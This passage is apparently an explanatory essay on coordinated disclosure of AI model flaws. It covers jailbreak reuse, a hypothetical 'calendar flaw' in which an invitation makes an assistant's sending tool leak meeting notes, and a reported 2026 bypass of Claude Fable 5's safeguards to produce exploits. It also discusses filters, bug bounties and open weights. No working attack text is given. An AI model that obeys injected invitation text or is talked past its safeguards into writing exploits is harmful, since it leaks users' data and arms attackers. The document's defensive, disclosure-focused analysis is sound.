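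A jailbreak that took great effort to find may take almost none to reuse once someone publishes it, and it may work on every copy of the model. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore protects users best when the developer can also detect a new attack quickly and respond.

Writing in 2025, Sinha and colleagues saw one advantage for AI, that companies were not yet locked into insecure designs. It is much easier to separate reading from sending when an assistant is first built than after customers rely on it.

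### Whom to tell when many models share a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, testers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then tell the public after an agreed time. For the calendar flaw, they would first tell both the company that sells the assistant and the developer of its model. If the same text works on other models, their developers need to know too. When Nasr and colleagues found that repeated words made ChatGPT leak training data, OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this.

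A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen when people treat a shared weakness as one model's flaw. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it couldn't check users' nationality. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, could do the same.

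Anthropic trained a new filter and made the model available again. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, a figure that a US government centre confirmed. This is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't measure resistance to others.

Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability an attacker gains, how many harmful tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. These criteria are reasonable for a chatbot that might help a criminal, but they would be of little use in rating the calendar flaw, which exposes someone's meeting notes without giving the attacker any new skill. Resilient Cyber similarly objects that the same jailbreak is far more serious on an agent with access to a company's systems than on a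 customer-service chatbot.

Open weights make disclosure even harder. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or its filters for everyone at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them, even if it publishes a better version, and attackers can study their copies without limit. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect longer disclosure periods and more parties to inform. Those parties should include companies that run the model, because they can restrict its tools even if they can't retrain it.

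### Bounties, legal protection and silence

Testers need some assurance that they won't be sued for reporting a flaw. AI companies' usage policies often lack this protection, and Sinha and colleagues recommend that companies provide it through research exemptions and bug bounties. A bounty also states which systems testers may attack and what kinds of flaw qualify. OpenAI offers credit for accepted reports and may pay for those submitted through its bounty programme, but it sends jailbreaks and other safety problems to separate channels. The tester who finds the calendar flaw has to work out whether it is a security or a safety problem before reporting it, and a flaw that is both may need two reports.

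Reports of flaws in models also compete for attention with reports of the many flaws that AI now finds in ordinary software. At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) heard that the growing volume was straining every stage from checking reports to repairing the flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the programme has since let OpenAI and Anthropic assign CVE numbers to some of the flaws their models find, in a temporary trial. A useful report on a model therefore needs enough detail for a busy reader to confirm the flaw, including the model's version, its settings and tools, and the number of attempts and successes.

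There is good reason to keep some details of a flaw from the public. Anyone can copy a working prompt without technical skill, and it may succeed against models whose developers haven't heard of it. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent until it has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation". But if a weakness can never be fully repaired, that condition could delay publication for a long time. Meanwhile, customers can't judge their risk, and other developers may repeat the mistake. An agreed deadline, such as the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI, prevents an open-ended delay.

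The testers can also leave some details out of the public account. For the calendar flaw, they would send the full text of the invitation to the developers who can test repairs against it. The public account could explain that an invitation could trigger the sending tool, name the affected versions, and give the success rates before and after the repair. Other companies could then check their own assistants for the same flaw, but readers would not have an invitation to copy.
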